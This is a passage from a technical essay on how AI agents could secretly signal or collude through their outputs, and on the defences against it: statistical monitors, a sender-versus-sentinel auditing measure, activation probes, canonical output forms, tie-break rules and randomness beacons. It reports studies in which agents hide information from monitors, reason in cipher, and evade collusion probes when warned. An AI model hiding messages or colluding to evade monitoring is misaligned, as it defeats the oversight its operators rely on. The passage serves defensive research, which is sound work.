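More capable models should help observers as well as agents. A better monitor can interpret messages more accurately, test agents more thoroughly and find more channels. Schroeder de Witt replies that the two sides benefit in different ways. Agents can defeat interpretation by disguising their messages, and if they can verify each other's identity, they can also defeat a test in which the observer poses as a partner. Observers can use better models to reduce how much information the agents can pass, but the agents can then use the remaining capacity to send the most harmful fact. The planning and coordination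 skills that make agents commercially useful also help them choose that fact and act on it together.

The reply shows that better monitoring need not restore the link between bits and harm, but it does not measure which side gains more in practice. It also leaves out defences that don't require reading the signal. For example, a capable model could help the delivery company work out which details from the client's file the planning agent needs, and withhold the warehouse plans from it. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that the harm stays bounded even if a hidden signal gets through. The furniture maker could do this by securing contracts with the warehouse's customers before anyone outside the firm can learn of the closure.

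## What an observer can and cannot detect

Securing the warehouse's customers early would limit the damage from one leak, but the delivery company would still want to know whether its agent was signalling. It could study the published schedules for signs of a code. A standard argument in steganography shows that this can be useless, however skilled the observer is. The argument depends on strict conditions that real agents and observers often don't meet.

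### The argument that watching fails

The argument has three steps:

1. The observer sees only the agent's actions.
2. The signalling agent's actions have the same probability distribution as an honest agent's, including the probabilities of whole sequences.
3. Every test of those actions therefore raises the alarm equally often for both agents.

If the company's test wrongly flags an honest agent on 1% of evenings, it will also flag the signalling agent on 1% of evenings, because the result depends only on the schedules and the two agents are equally likely to publish any given schedule. The test is therefore no better than flagging agents at random. More computing power or a longer record wouldn't help.

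Pandey and colleagues prove that an observer gains nothing by also watching the receiver if the receiver reacts to each message in a fixed way. Suppose a competitor calls on the warehouse's customers after every schedule from 5 to 8. It would make the same number of calls whether the agent was honest or signalling. More of the calls would be well timed if the agent was signalling, but only someone who knew the client's plans could see that.

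### Perfect and computational concealment

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring concealment by relative entropy, which compares two probability distributions. If an honest agent takes action x with probability P(x) and a signalling agent takes it with probability Q(x), the relative entropy in bits is

D(P‖Q) = sum over actions x of P(x) × log2(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which is perfect concealment.

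The agent that publishes one of schedules 5 to 8 for a closing and one of 1 to 4 otherwise achieves this if each evening concerns a different client and half the clients are closing. If 60% of clients are closing, the agent publishes each of schedules 5 to 8 with probability 0.15 and each of the others with probability 0.10. The honest agent still publishes each with probability 0.125, so

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 × log2(0.125/0.15) + 0.5 × log2(0.125/0.10) ≈ 0.029 bits

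At this level, a single evening provides almost no evidence. If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of evenings, the best possible test catches the signalling agent on 1.2%. But relative entropy adds up over independent evenings and reaches 2.9 bits after 100, so an agent that is hard to detect after a week may be detectable after a year.

Cachin's measure allows the observer unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) set a weaker standard, under which a signal is hidden if no test that a computer could feasibly run has more than a negligible advantage. A test's advantage is how much more often it raises the alarm for a signalling agent than for an honest one. The two agents' distributions of actions may differ, as long as nobody can find the difference in practice. Bellare and colleagues later used the same kind of standard for substituted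 encryption programs.

In the journal version of the paper, Hopper and colleagues prove that this kind of concealment is possible only if one-way functions exist and someone can sample the honest behaviour, meaning produce fresh examples of it. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

### Whose model of honest behaviour is better

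To match an honest agent's distribution, the sender has to know something about it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure methods for sources with limited memory, and shows that some assumption of this kind about the source is unavoidable. A human spy who forges innocent letters has to guess what real ones look like, but an AI agent can generate its own ordinary output and use that as a model.

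Pandey and colleagues tested this with two senders in their incident-reporting task. The first revealed a private bit in all 8,192 test rounds but slightly changed the distribution of messages. The second was designed to keep the distribution almost unchanged, and still revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. The table gives each monitor's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a random signalling example as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

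| What the monitor uses | Sender that changes the distribution | Sender that almost preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| General features of one message | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| The first sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code and the true private bits, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second sender nearly meets the second step of the argument, but its task was easier because the researchers let it draw on other records for the same route and the private bit could change from one round to the next. The warehouse closure lasts for months. An agent that published one of schedules 5 to 8 every evening because of the closure would soon look odd, since an honest agent would do so ten evenings in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Pandey and colleagues agree that such repetition exposes a sender to a monitor that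 knows the code, but they also show that a lasting fact can sometimes leak without changing the distribution of the whole record.

The bottom row of the table shows how the private facts help an observer, who can use them to check directly whether the messages depend on the secret. Noninterference forbids such dependence. A shared secret key can defeat even this check, as it does with backdoored devices.

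Pandey and colleagues also found that, in the balanced case they analyse, the first sender's effect on the distribution is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the private fact. Training honest agents to reveal less would therefore make this kind of signalling harder to spot.

Anderson pointed out that the warden also needs a model of honest behaviour to detect hidden messages, and that the danger for the prisoners is that the warden's model may be better than theirs. For AI agents, the observer's model is often poor. The delivery company could record what its agent usually does, but if the agent has been signalling from the start, that record already includes the signal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circularity for the reasoning that language models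 write out. To collect innocent examples, someone must already be able to tell which ones are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies between models, so a baseline from one may not suit another.

Without a baseline, observers tend to judge by whether something looks strange. Anwar and colleagues note that this leads to both false alarms and missed messages, because odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training and a hidden message can read normally.

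### Observers that intervene

An observer can also interfere with possible signals. Anderson recalls that American postal censors in the Second World War deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

According to Anderson, such a warden can block a channel completely if the warden's model of the communication is at least as good as the prisoners' and the hidden information separates cleanly from the visible information. The choice among eight equally good schedules separates cleanly from the deliveries, so the company could replace it without harming the service. In free text, the hidden part may not separate cleanly from the meaning, and then the warden can often only add noise to reduce how much gets through. An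 observer who can replay the agent's run can also check whether the prescribed procedure produced the action.

### How many observations a test needs

When concealment is imperfect, a patient observer can win. A useful rule is that the number of independent observations has to be of the order of

ln(1/α) / Δ²

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and Δ is the largest advantage that any test has on a single observation. In the example with 60% of clients closing, the best single-evening test simply asks whether the schedule was one of 5 to 8. The answer is yes on 60% of evenings for the signalling agent and 50% for the honest one, so Δ is 0.1. With α at 0.01, the rule gives 4.6/0.01, or about 460 evenings.

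The formula can be derived from a sequential test. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The company starts with a score of 1. Each evening it multiplies the score by Q(x)/P(x), which is 1.2 for a schedule from 5 to 8 and 0.8 for any other, and it raises the alarm if the score reaches 1/α, here 100. An honest agent's score has at most a 1% chance of getting that high, however long the company watches. The natural logarithm of the signalling agent's score rises by an average of about 2Δ², or 0.02, per evening. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the alarm comes after about 230 evenings on average.

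That is half of 460, which is why the rule holds only up to a constant. A company that wants to fix the test's length in advance could count the schedules from 5 to 8 and raise the alarm if they make up more than 55% of the total. It would need about 530 evenings to keep both false alarms and misses to 1%.

In the formula, making the false-alarm rate a hundred times smaller only doubles the number of observations needed, but making the advantage ten times smaller multiplies it by 100. An advantage of 0.01 therefore requires about 46,000 evenings. Anderson made the corresponding point about the prisoners, who must hide less and less in each message as the warden collects more messages.

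Collecting this many observations is impractical when decisions are rare. At one schedule an evening, 460 observations take 15 months, but the warehouse closes in the spring. If an agent makes one relevant decision a quarter, 460 observations would take 115 years. An agent that signals only once leaves no pattern to find. An operator that runs a thousand copies of the same agent could collect 460 decisions in a morning, but pooling them helps only if the copies deviate from honest behaviour in the same direction.

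The rule also holds only if the observer knows which test to run. If the company suspects a code but doesn't know which of the eight schedules mean "closing", it can test all 254 ways of dividing them, with a correspondingly lower false-alarm rate for each test. That raises the estimate only to about 1,000 evenings. With a thousand valid schedules, the same approach would take about 70,000 evenings, because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of schedules.

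Detection sometimes takes fewer messages than the rule suggests. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the best possible advantage on one message from the first sender was about 0.19, so the rule would require roughly 130 messages at a 1% false-alarm rate. Yet with 16 messages, their monitor caught 56% of signalling batches and raised false alarms on 1.6% of honest ones. A likely reason is that some messages openly stated private details. A few revealing messages can provide more evidence than many slightly unusual ones.

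### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for an honest baseline by measuring how much a message helps different readers make decisions. If a message contains something only the intended receiver can read, it should improve that receiver's decisions more than it improves anyone else's. They compare the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted stand-in that is about as capable but doesn't know the code.

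The auditor picks a task with known answers and measures how well each of them can do it with and without the message:

receiver's gain = receiver's score with the message − receiver's score without it

sentinel's gain = sentinel's score with the message − sentinel's score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Suppose the task is to say whether clients are closing warehouses. The suspected receiver is right 50% of the time without the schedules and 80% with them, a gain of 30 points. The sentinel goes from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 points. Dividing the 20-point gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.67, so the sentinel misses about two thirds of the receiver's gain in accuracy.

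This measure avoids the argument against watching because the auditor knows the right answers and can see whether the receiver's decisions improve. Even a perfectly concealed message can produce a gap. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than how many bits it contains, so one damaging bit can produce a larger gap than a long but unimportant message. The measure therefore suits the kind of leak Schroeder de Witt worries about.

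Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning because, they say, current models are still poor at hiding it. In one experiment, they gave a model its own reasoning in plain text and gave the sentinel a copy with some of the words in a simple cipher. When the sentinel was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when every word was readable to 1 when none was. A much smaller sentinel produced negative gaps when little of the text was in cipher, because it needed the reasoning more than the larger model did and so gained more from it.

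In a second experiment, three models kept track of a series of coin flips. One was trained to use a large set of codewords while doing so, one a smaller set, and one none.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large set | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Large set | Small set | 0.29 |
| Small set | No codewords | 0.70 |

In each of the last two pairs, two codewords are unfamiliar to the sentinel, but the gaps differ widely. Knowing part of a code apparently makes it easier to guess the rest. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also shrank the gap, because it worked out the codewords more often.

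A third experiment more closely resembled the threat. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on up to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher, for a task in which it hid a backdoor in a program. They then compared how well the trained model and the sentinels could recover the secret input that triggered the backdoor. The model's advantage over every sentinel grew with the number of training examples. Sentinels built on GPT-4.1 did better than those built on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they behaved more like the receiver.

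The size of the gap can depend on the task used to measure it. When the cipher left numbers untouched, the gap for solving mathematical problems stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough to solve them. On the same texts, the gap was much larger for detecting remarks that showed the model knew it was being tested. Similarly, an auditor who asks only about prices would miss a signal about warehouses.

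The gap measures whether information favours one reader, so an operator who wants to know whether information escapes at all needs a different test. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. Given the summaries, both the model and an untrained sentinel predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. By their definition nothing was hidden, because any capable reader could pick up the tone. Under noninterference, the tone would still be a leak if nationality was meant to stay private.

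The method also requires an auditor who can intercept the message, show it to both readers and observe their responses safely. This is easy when a model writes reasoning for its own use or when one operator runs both agents. The delivery company can't run its competitor's agent, so it would have to guess who the receiver is and build a substitute. A receiver that suspects a test can deliberately perform badly or save the information for later. A gap can also appear because the sentinel is less capable, though comparing several strong sentinels makes this easier to rule out.

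### Looking inside the models

The first step of the argument does not apply to an observer who can see more than actions, such as a language model's activations, the arrays of numbers it computes as it runs. Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They combined the probe results for all the agents in a group, for example by checking whether two agents' results stood apart from the rest.

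The training examples came from committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to secretly steer the vote. The researchers tested the probes, without further training, on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and tipped off a partner through ordinary table talk. The partners invented a new code before each game. For each of the four models, the best method reached an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00.

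Monitors that read only the conversation did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game, including the honest ones, as collusion.

The blackjack test had only 20 colluding games and 20 honest ones, so even a probe that raised no false alarms could have a real false-alarm rate above 10%. Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review, where the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Rose and colleagues then tested agents that had started approving each other's work without being told to. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. It isn't clear whether those agents were colluding deliberately or just judging badly.

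Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, question what the probes detect. In the committee tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the Oxford recipe couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers (AUC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, separated them almost perfectly. But its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model read. In repeats with other models and another task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

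An agent's own decision to collude does leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine.

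A probe that mainly detects instructions can still be useful when the operator can't see them, for example if they arrive in an email that the agent reads. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model, so that no prompt mentioned it, and their probe almost always ranked those agents as more suspicious than honest ones (AUC 0.995). But the alarm threshold from the earlier tests produced false alarms in more than a fifth of honest runs, so it would have needed resetting.

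Agents that know they are being monitored are harder to detect. Detection fell from 87% of attempts to 71% when the researchers warned the agents, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the probe. Resetting the threshold restored much of the lost detection. The researchers did not train agents to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

In all of these experiments, the agents were hiding a goal. The delivery agent's accidental response to the word "northern" involves no hidden goal, so there is no obvious reason to expect a collusion probe to detect it.

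Probes also need access to each model's activations. Developers have this for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are published. A delivery company that rents its agent over the internet usually sees only text and tool calls, so it would have to ask the supplier to do the monitoring. It could not see the activations of a competitor's agent that reads the schedules on the public website.

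## Allowing only one valid form of each output

If the agent had no choice of schedule, the delivery company would not need to look for a signal in that choice. Canonicalisation removes the choice by reducing all equivalent outputs to a single prescribed one. It can fix how the agent writes a given schedule, including the order of the fields, the spelling of street names and the format of numbers. It can also fix which of several equally good schedules the agent publishes. This is harder than standardising the format, which is mostly routine engineering, because somebody has to confirm that the agent picked the prescribed schedule.

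### One way to write each schedule

Software often exchanges data as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Two JSON files can contain different characters and still mean the same thing to every program that reads them, because a writer may list the fields in any order and write the same number as 9.5 or 9.50. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, describes the standard remedy, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which gives each set of data exactly one written form. The scheme sorts the fields by name, writes each number in its shortest form and replaces characters with codes only where required.

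The scheme doesn't change the order of lists, since the order often matters. If a company's schedule lists ten deliveries in no meaningful order, the company has to add its own rule, such as sorting them by time and then by address. It also has to choose between "St" and "Street". These rules remove the 21.8 bits that the order could carry, and any that the spelling could carry.

Tests suggest that rules of this kind work well on the channels they cover. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for agents' outgoing messages that deals with invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of fields. The measured capacity of all these channels fell to zero. Rounding the sending times still left about a fifth of the timing channel open, and the filter closed it only by releasing messages at a controlled pace. The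 delivery company would therefore publish at exactly eight o'clock every evening, regardless of when the agent finishes. These results apply only to the signalling methods that the designers tested.

Someone also has to decide which outputs are equivalent. In one of Tailor's examples, the checker treats "notify" as another name for the action "report" and accepts only "report". That is harmless if the two words trigger the same action. If "notify" also sends a message to a manager, merging them changes what the agent does and can damage the task. But if the rule leaves equivalent outputs unmerged, the agent can still choose between them.

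Allowing only one valid form of each output still leaves an agent free to choose its plan, just as the FCC's limits on bid amounts left bidders free to choose where to bid.

### One schedule out of eight

A tie-break rule is a fixed, checkable rule that picks one member of the valid set. Suppose the company adopts the rule "cheapest, then first in alphabetical order". Schedules 2, 5 and 7 each cost $412.60 in wages and fuel. The other five cost a few cents more, a difference nobody had cared about before, but it now rules them out. Of the remaining three, schedule 2 starts with Mill Lane, schedule 5 with Abbey Road and schedule 7 with Station Street, so the agent must publish schedule 5.

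An agent that follows the rule must choose schedule 5 whether the furniture maker is closing the warehouse or keeping it. The probability of schedule 5 is 1 in both cases, so the choice carries log2 1 = 0 bits and the agent passes the noninterference test. The rule also stops accidental habits, even if nobody has discovered them.

This works only if the client's file can't affect anything the rule uses. If the agent estimates the driving times itself, a small adjustment to one estimate can change which schedule is cheapest, so the estimates should come from a source that the agent doesn't control. The company also has to standardize the spelling of street names before it compares schedules alphabetically. "Saint Mary's Road" comes before "Sandy Lane", but "St Mary's Road" comes after it, so an agent that could choose the spelling could influence which schedule is selected.

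The rule has drawbacks too. Abbey Road gets the early delivery in every tie, whereas a random tie-break would share early deliveries more fairly. The rule also doesn't account for anything the company forgot to include in it. An agent with more freedom might avoid a junction that drivers dislike, even though the detour costs ten cents.

Pandey and colleagues tested a strict form of canonicalisation in their incident-reporting task. A small program read the route from each message the sender wrote and passed on one fixed text for that route, or "REJECT" if it found no acceptable route. With 16 routes, the receiver could see only 17 different messages. Its decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons. A reader who knew the code had recovered the private bit in every round before the change, but was right 49.95% of the time afterwards, which is no better than chance.

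Each incident has one correct route, so a sender behind this program can reveal the private bit only by misrouting some incidents. Pandey and colleagues calculate that, at the observed error rate of 1.4%, a message can reveal at most 0.028 bits of information about the private bit, even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. But the method doesn't suit receivers that need free text. It also depends on each incident having only one correct route. If eight routes were equally acceptable, the sender could choose among them, even with fixed texts.

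### Checking that no earlier schedule exists

Suppose an outside auditor with a list of the day's parcels wants to confirm that schedule 5 follows the rule. To check that it is valid, the auditor only has to compare it with the delivery windows and the drivers' hours. To confirm that it is the prescribed schedule, the auditor must also establish that no valid schedule costs less and that none with the same cost comes earlier in the alphabet, which means ruling out every schedule the agent did not publish. Asking the agent for a list of all the valid schedules doesn't help, because the agent could leave some out.

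A computer that tests a million orderings a second could try every ordering of 10 stops in four seconds. With 20 stops, it would need about 77,000 years. Good planning software avoids most of this work by ruling out large groups of orderings at once, but the auditor then has to trust the software or check how it ruled them out.

It is much easier to prove that an agent broke the rule than that it obeyed. One valid schedule that is cheaper than the agent's, or that costs the same and comes earlier in alphabetical order, proves the violation, and anyone with the parcel list can check it quickly. The company could run a second planning program to look for such a schedule. If the program finds none, that is some evidence that the agent obeyed, but not proof.

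*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Paul Christiano, 2010) describes using yes-or-no questions to extract the shortest, alphabetically earliest proof a hostile AI could find. The aim was to give the AI no influence over which proof emerged. In a later note, Christiano concedes that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives reasons to think that no tie-break rule will solve the auditor's problem in general. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A proposed answer is quick to check, but there is no known quick way to check that it is the alphabetically first valid one, as Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) note in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*.

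A different ordering probably wouldn't help. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that if any rule gave each satisfiable formula one prescribed answer that a checker could quickly confirm, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its lower levels. The hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most experts think such a collapse is unlikely. Goldwasser and colleagues later proved a similar result for a checker that can question an all-powerful helper for a fixed number of rounds. If the number of rounds can grow with the formula, the helper can prove that an answer is alphabetically first, but doing so may take far more computing power than finding a valid answer.

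These results concern the hardest cases, so a particular evening's schedule may still be easy to check. They also do not apply to some kinds of problem. In linear programming, a common method for planning production and transport, an answer can come with a short proof that it is the prescribed one.

Planning software can sometimes supply the missing evidence. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) concerns certificates showing both that an answer works and that nothing better exists. For example, when the task is to pair off as many people as possible, a certain way of grouping them proves that no more pairs can be made. For more general planning problems, the optimisation software in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) can write a certificate that a separate program checks. Its developers say the extra work takes no longer than solving the problem.

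The company could first use such software to obtain a certificate that no valid schedule costs less than $412.60. It could then obtain a second certificate that no valid schedule at that price comes before schedule 5 in alphabetical order.

Certificates are worth having even when nobody suspects the software of signalling. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), proof records showed that Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, had wrongly reported an answer as the best one nine times, on four problems. A company that relied on those reports could have accused an honest agent of breaking the rule, or cleared a dishonest one. For the method the researchers tested most closely, writing the records added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking them took almost six times as long as solving the problems. The researchers expect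 the checking time to fall considerably.

Vehicle routing may not offer even this. *KAYROS* (2026), a routing program for journeys whose duration depends on the time of day, issues a certificate recording that four runs with different settings reached the same solution. Checking that certificate requires running the program again. If the program runs out of time before certifying an answer, it returns "OPEN".

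The company needs a rule for that outcome as well. If the agent may publish the best schedule it has found so far, it can influence the result by choosing where to search and when to stop. A fixed fallback, such as visiting the streets in postcode order, would prevent this but might cost more.

Many agent outputs have no obvious selection rule like "choose the cheapest" that would leave only one valid option. An agent that writes a summary for a client could choose among a vast number of acceptable texts, and nobody can list them all to pick the first. A company can still fix the template and the facts that each field must contain, but this works only if the client doesn't need free text.

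### Signatures with only one valid form

Digital signatures are a clear example, because some schemes allow exactly one valid signature for each message. An outsider who checks that a signature is valid therefore also confirms that it is the prescribed one. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) call these unique signatures and show in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* that they resist hidden changes to the signing program, much as Bellare and colleagues had shown for encryption.

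The guarantee requires an honestly generated key and covers only attacks in which the signatures always, or almost always, pass the check. It doesn't cover a program that misbehaves on one secretly chosen message. By contrast, in a broad class of schemes that use randomness, an attacker can leak the key undetected even if each signature uses only one random bit. Users don't have to give up speed for the protection of unique signatures, since Ateniese and colleagues count them among the fastest and most established.

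A signing program can also be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same signature for the same message, even though other signatures would be valid. The best-known example is RFC 6979, an internet specification by Pornin (2013), *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*. Each DSA signature uses a random number, k, and even a slight bias in k can expose the private key. Cheap devices such as smartcards often lack a good source of randomness, so RFC 6979 has the signer compute k from the private key and the message instead.

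Using a fixed procedure to derive k protects an honest signer from bad randomness, but a signer that ignores the procedure and picks another k still produces a valid signature. An outsider can't tell the difference, because the prescribed values of k look random to anyone without the private key.

*Small update to BIP 62* (Voisine, 2014), a message to a Bitcoin mailing list, quotes the developer Gregory Maxwell on why a verifier can't repeat the calculation. The calculation uses the private key, and anyone who learned k could work out that key. Maxwell thought the signer could get around this either by committing to k in advance and using each key only once, or by supplying a very advanced zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Maxwell also recalled a digital currency whose designers had apparently expected deterministic signing to stop people from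 trying many signatures to improve their chances of earning new coins. Nothing forced them to sign deterministically, so the currency remained vulnerable. Ateniese and colleagues likewise found that their attacks work on some deterministic schemes whose signatures are not unique.

A device's owner who holds the private key can recompute the prescribed signature and compare it with the one the device produced. Pornin includes worked examples that programmers can use to test their software. An outsider without the key could ask the device to sign the same message twice and check whether the signatures differ, but a program that departs from the procedure consistently would pass this test.

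Switching off an AI agent's randomness makes its choice repeatable, but a checker would still accept other actions. Similarly, a signer that follows RFC 6979 always produces the same signature for a given key and message, but a verifier would accept others. A tie-break rule can leave only one valid action, as a unique signature scheme leaves only one valid signature for each key and message, but only if the checker can confirm that the agent followed the rule.

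### Tests on two small models

Tailor tested the envelope protocol with rules on the form and content of messages. To pass the checker, a message must fit a fixed template, write its fields in canonical form and follow the current policy. A public rule settles ties between acceptable plans. The message must also carry a proof that it came from the permitted information by the prescribed steps. This could be a zero-knowledge proof of the kind Maxwell had in mind or a certificate from secure hardware.

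The experiments measured "decoder advantage", which is how much more often a program that reads the messages guesses a secret correctly than one that always guesses the most likely secret. In synthetic tests with strict controls, the highest decoder advantage was zero, but this doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Suppose one client in 100 is closing a warehouse, and a message raises the chance for one client to one in five. The best guess is still that the client is keeping the warehouse, so the decoder advantage is zero, but a competitor has learned something valuable. Tailor's separate estimate of the mutual information in these tests reached 0.0636 bits, although a small sample can produce an estimate of that size by chance.

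The other tests used two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated each kind of task with seven random seeds. In the table, usefulness is a score from 0 to 1.

| Task | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.02 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Group decisions | 0.04 | 98% | 0.92 |
| Using tools | 0.13 | 60% | 0.70 |
| Planning | 0.35 | 67% | 0.72 |
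| Negotiation | 0.35 | 84% | 0.92 |

A sixth kind of task, labelled only "TEPS", had a decoder advantage of 0.26. Tailor attributes the differences between tasks to the number of acceptable plans, as the theorem about open alternatives would suggest. A summary that has to fill fixed fields allows fewer choices than a negotiation. Tool use fits this explanation less well, because it also offers many options but leaked much less than planning.

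Tailor also compared several simpler ways of handling messages. The figures are averages.

| Treatment | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 0.315 | 62.5% | 0.705 |
| Raw messages with a later audit | 0.315 | 62.5% | 0.705 |
| Paraphrased messages | 0.241 | 59.7% | 0.704 |
| Messages in a fixed template (schema-only) | 0.000 | 83.3% | 0.900 |

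Paraphrasing removed only about a quarter of the decoder's advantage, probably because it changes a message's wording but not the plan the message describes. If the delivery agent describes schedule 5 in an email, a paraphrase of the email still describes schedule 5. The audit made no difference because it didn't alter or block any messages.

The result for schema-only messages is harder to interpret. These messages had no proofs attached but also scored zero, so the comparison can't show that proofs reduce leakage any further. A template also shouldn't stop an agent from signalling through its choice between two plans that both fit the template. The templates in these tests may have left only one acceptable answer, or the decoder may have missed the remaining signal. The averages also look odd next to the results by task, where planning and negotiation leaked slightly more than raw messages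 did on average. Results by task for the simpler treatments might have explained this, but Tailor doesn't give them.

The experiments don't clearly measure how much the restrictions reduce usefulness. The lowest usefulness score was 0.886 in the synthetic tests and 0.434 with the real models, which struggled most with planning and tools. But raw messages averaged only 0.705, so some of the poor scores may reflect the limits of small models. Templates appear to have helped the models. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because Tailor's definition of usefulness includes correct structure and obedience to policy, but the models also completed more tasks exactly with templates.

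The clearest drawback was delay, with a median of 27.5 seconds per message when every message needed a full proof. That hardly matters for a schedule sent once an evening, but it would add about 46 minutes to a conversation of 100 messages. When Tailor required a proof for only about one message in six, the median delay for messages without one was a third of a millisecond. The checker still tested every message against the other rules.

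All these results come from one preprint. In the attack tests, Tailor had a program try at least 15 strategies from a prepared set for signalling past the controls. The highest decoder advantage was 0.05, which looks reassuring, but Tailor also reports a "worst-case leakage" of 2.585 bits without explaining how to interpret it.

That number equals log2 6, the information in one roll of a die. It may be only the maximum for a choice among six options, which doesn't measure how much the messages revealed. But it could also mean that six distinguishable messages got past the controls. If there were 100 equally likely secrets, six such messages would raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to about 6%, which is a decoder advantage of 0.05. Despite that low advantage, the channel would carry almost as much information as the delivery agent's free choice among eight schedules.

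## Letting public randomness or a committed seed make the choice

A tie-break rule stops the delivery agent from choosing the schedule, but an auditor may not be able to confirm that the agent followed the rule. A random draw avoids this problem because nobody has to work out which schedule is cheapest or comes first in the alphabet. But an agent could pick schedule 5 on purpose and claim it came up at random. The company therefore needs a random number that the agent can't influence and that anyone can look up afterwards.

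### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at set times. Michael Rabin proposed it in *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983), partly to help people sign contracts by electronic mail. Neither party wants to sign first, because the other could then hold a signed contract and still walk away. Rabin pointed out that a fair exchange of this kind is provably impossible without a trusted intermediary, but that with a beacon, the chance of one party cheating the other is small.

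*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the beacon that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 2013. The beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each entry also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so if the operator rewrote an old entry, it would no longer match the hash stored in the next. The cryptographer Ron Rivest had suggested to NIST that public randomness could help audit voting machines. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists other uses, such as assigning court cases to judges and choosing which officials to audit.

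A beacon with a single operator requires trust in that operator. Verdict gives the example of Eddie Tipton, who rigged draws of the US lottery Hot Lotto while he was an information security director at the organisation behind them. The drand network has many organisations generate the numbers together. Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019) names Cloudflare and the University of Chile among the first members. The network originally published a number every minute, and according to drand (2023), a newer version does so every three seconds. No member can produce the numbers alone, since a minimum number of the members' computers must take part. But drand acknowledges that an attacker who controlled more computers than that minimum could work out the whole sequence.

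### Drawing one of the eight schedules

Kelsey and colleagues set out a procedure for random draws that outsiders can check later. The delivery company could apply it like this:

1. At 7:30 in the evening, the company publishes the eight valid schedules as a numbered list. It announces that the NIST beacon's number for 7:45 will select one of them, and how.
2. At 7:45, the beacon publishes its number.
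3. The company divides the number by 8 and adds 1 to the remainder, which gives a result from 1 to 8.
4. At eight o'clock, the company publishes the schedule in that position as the plan for the next day.

If the beacon's number ends in 236, for example, the remainder is 4 and the company must publish schedule 5. Only the last three digits matter, because 8 divides 1,000. All eight results are equally likely, because 8 divides 2^512. With ten schedules, some results would be very slightly more likely. Kelsey and colleagues calculate that this bias stays below 1 in 2^128 for any list of up to 2^384 entries.

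A company that doesn't want to show its clients seven unused schedules can publish a hash of the list at 7:30 and give the list itself to an auditor. The hash commits the company to the list without revealing it.

Each schedule now has a probability of 1/8 whether the furniture maker is closing its warehouse or keeping it. To confirm that the agent followed the draw, a checker only has to repeat one division. In terms of information, if R is the beacon's number, then for someone who knows R and the list,

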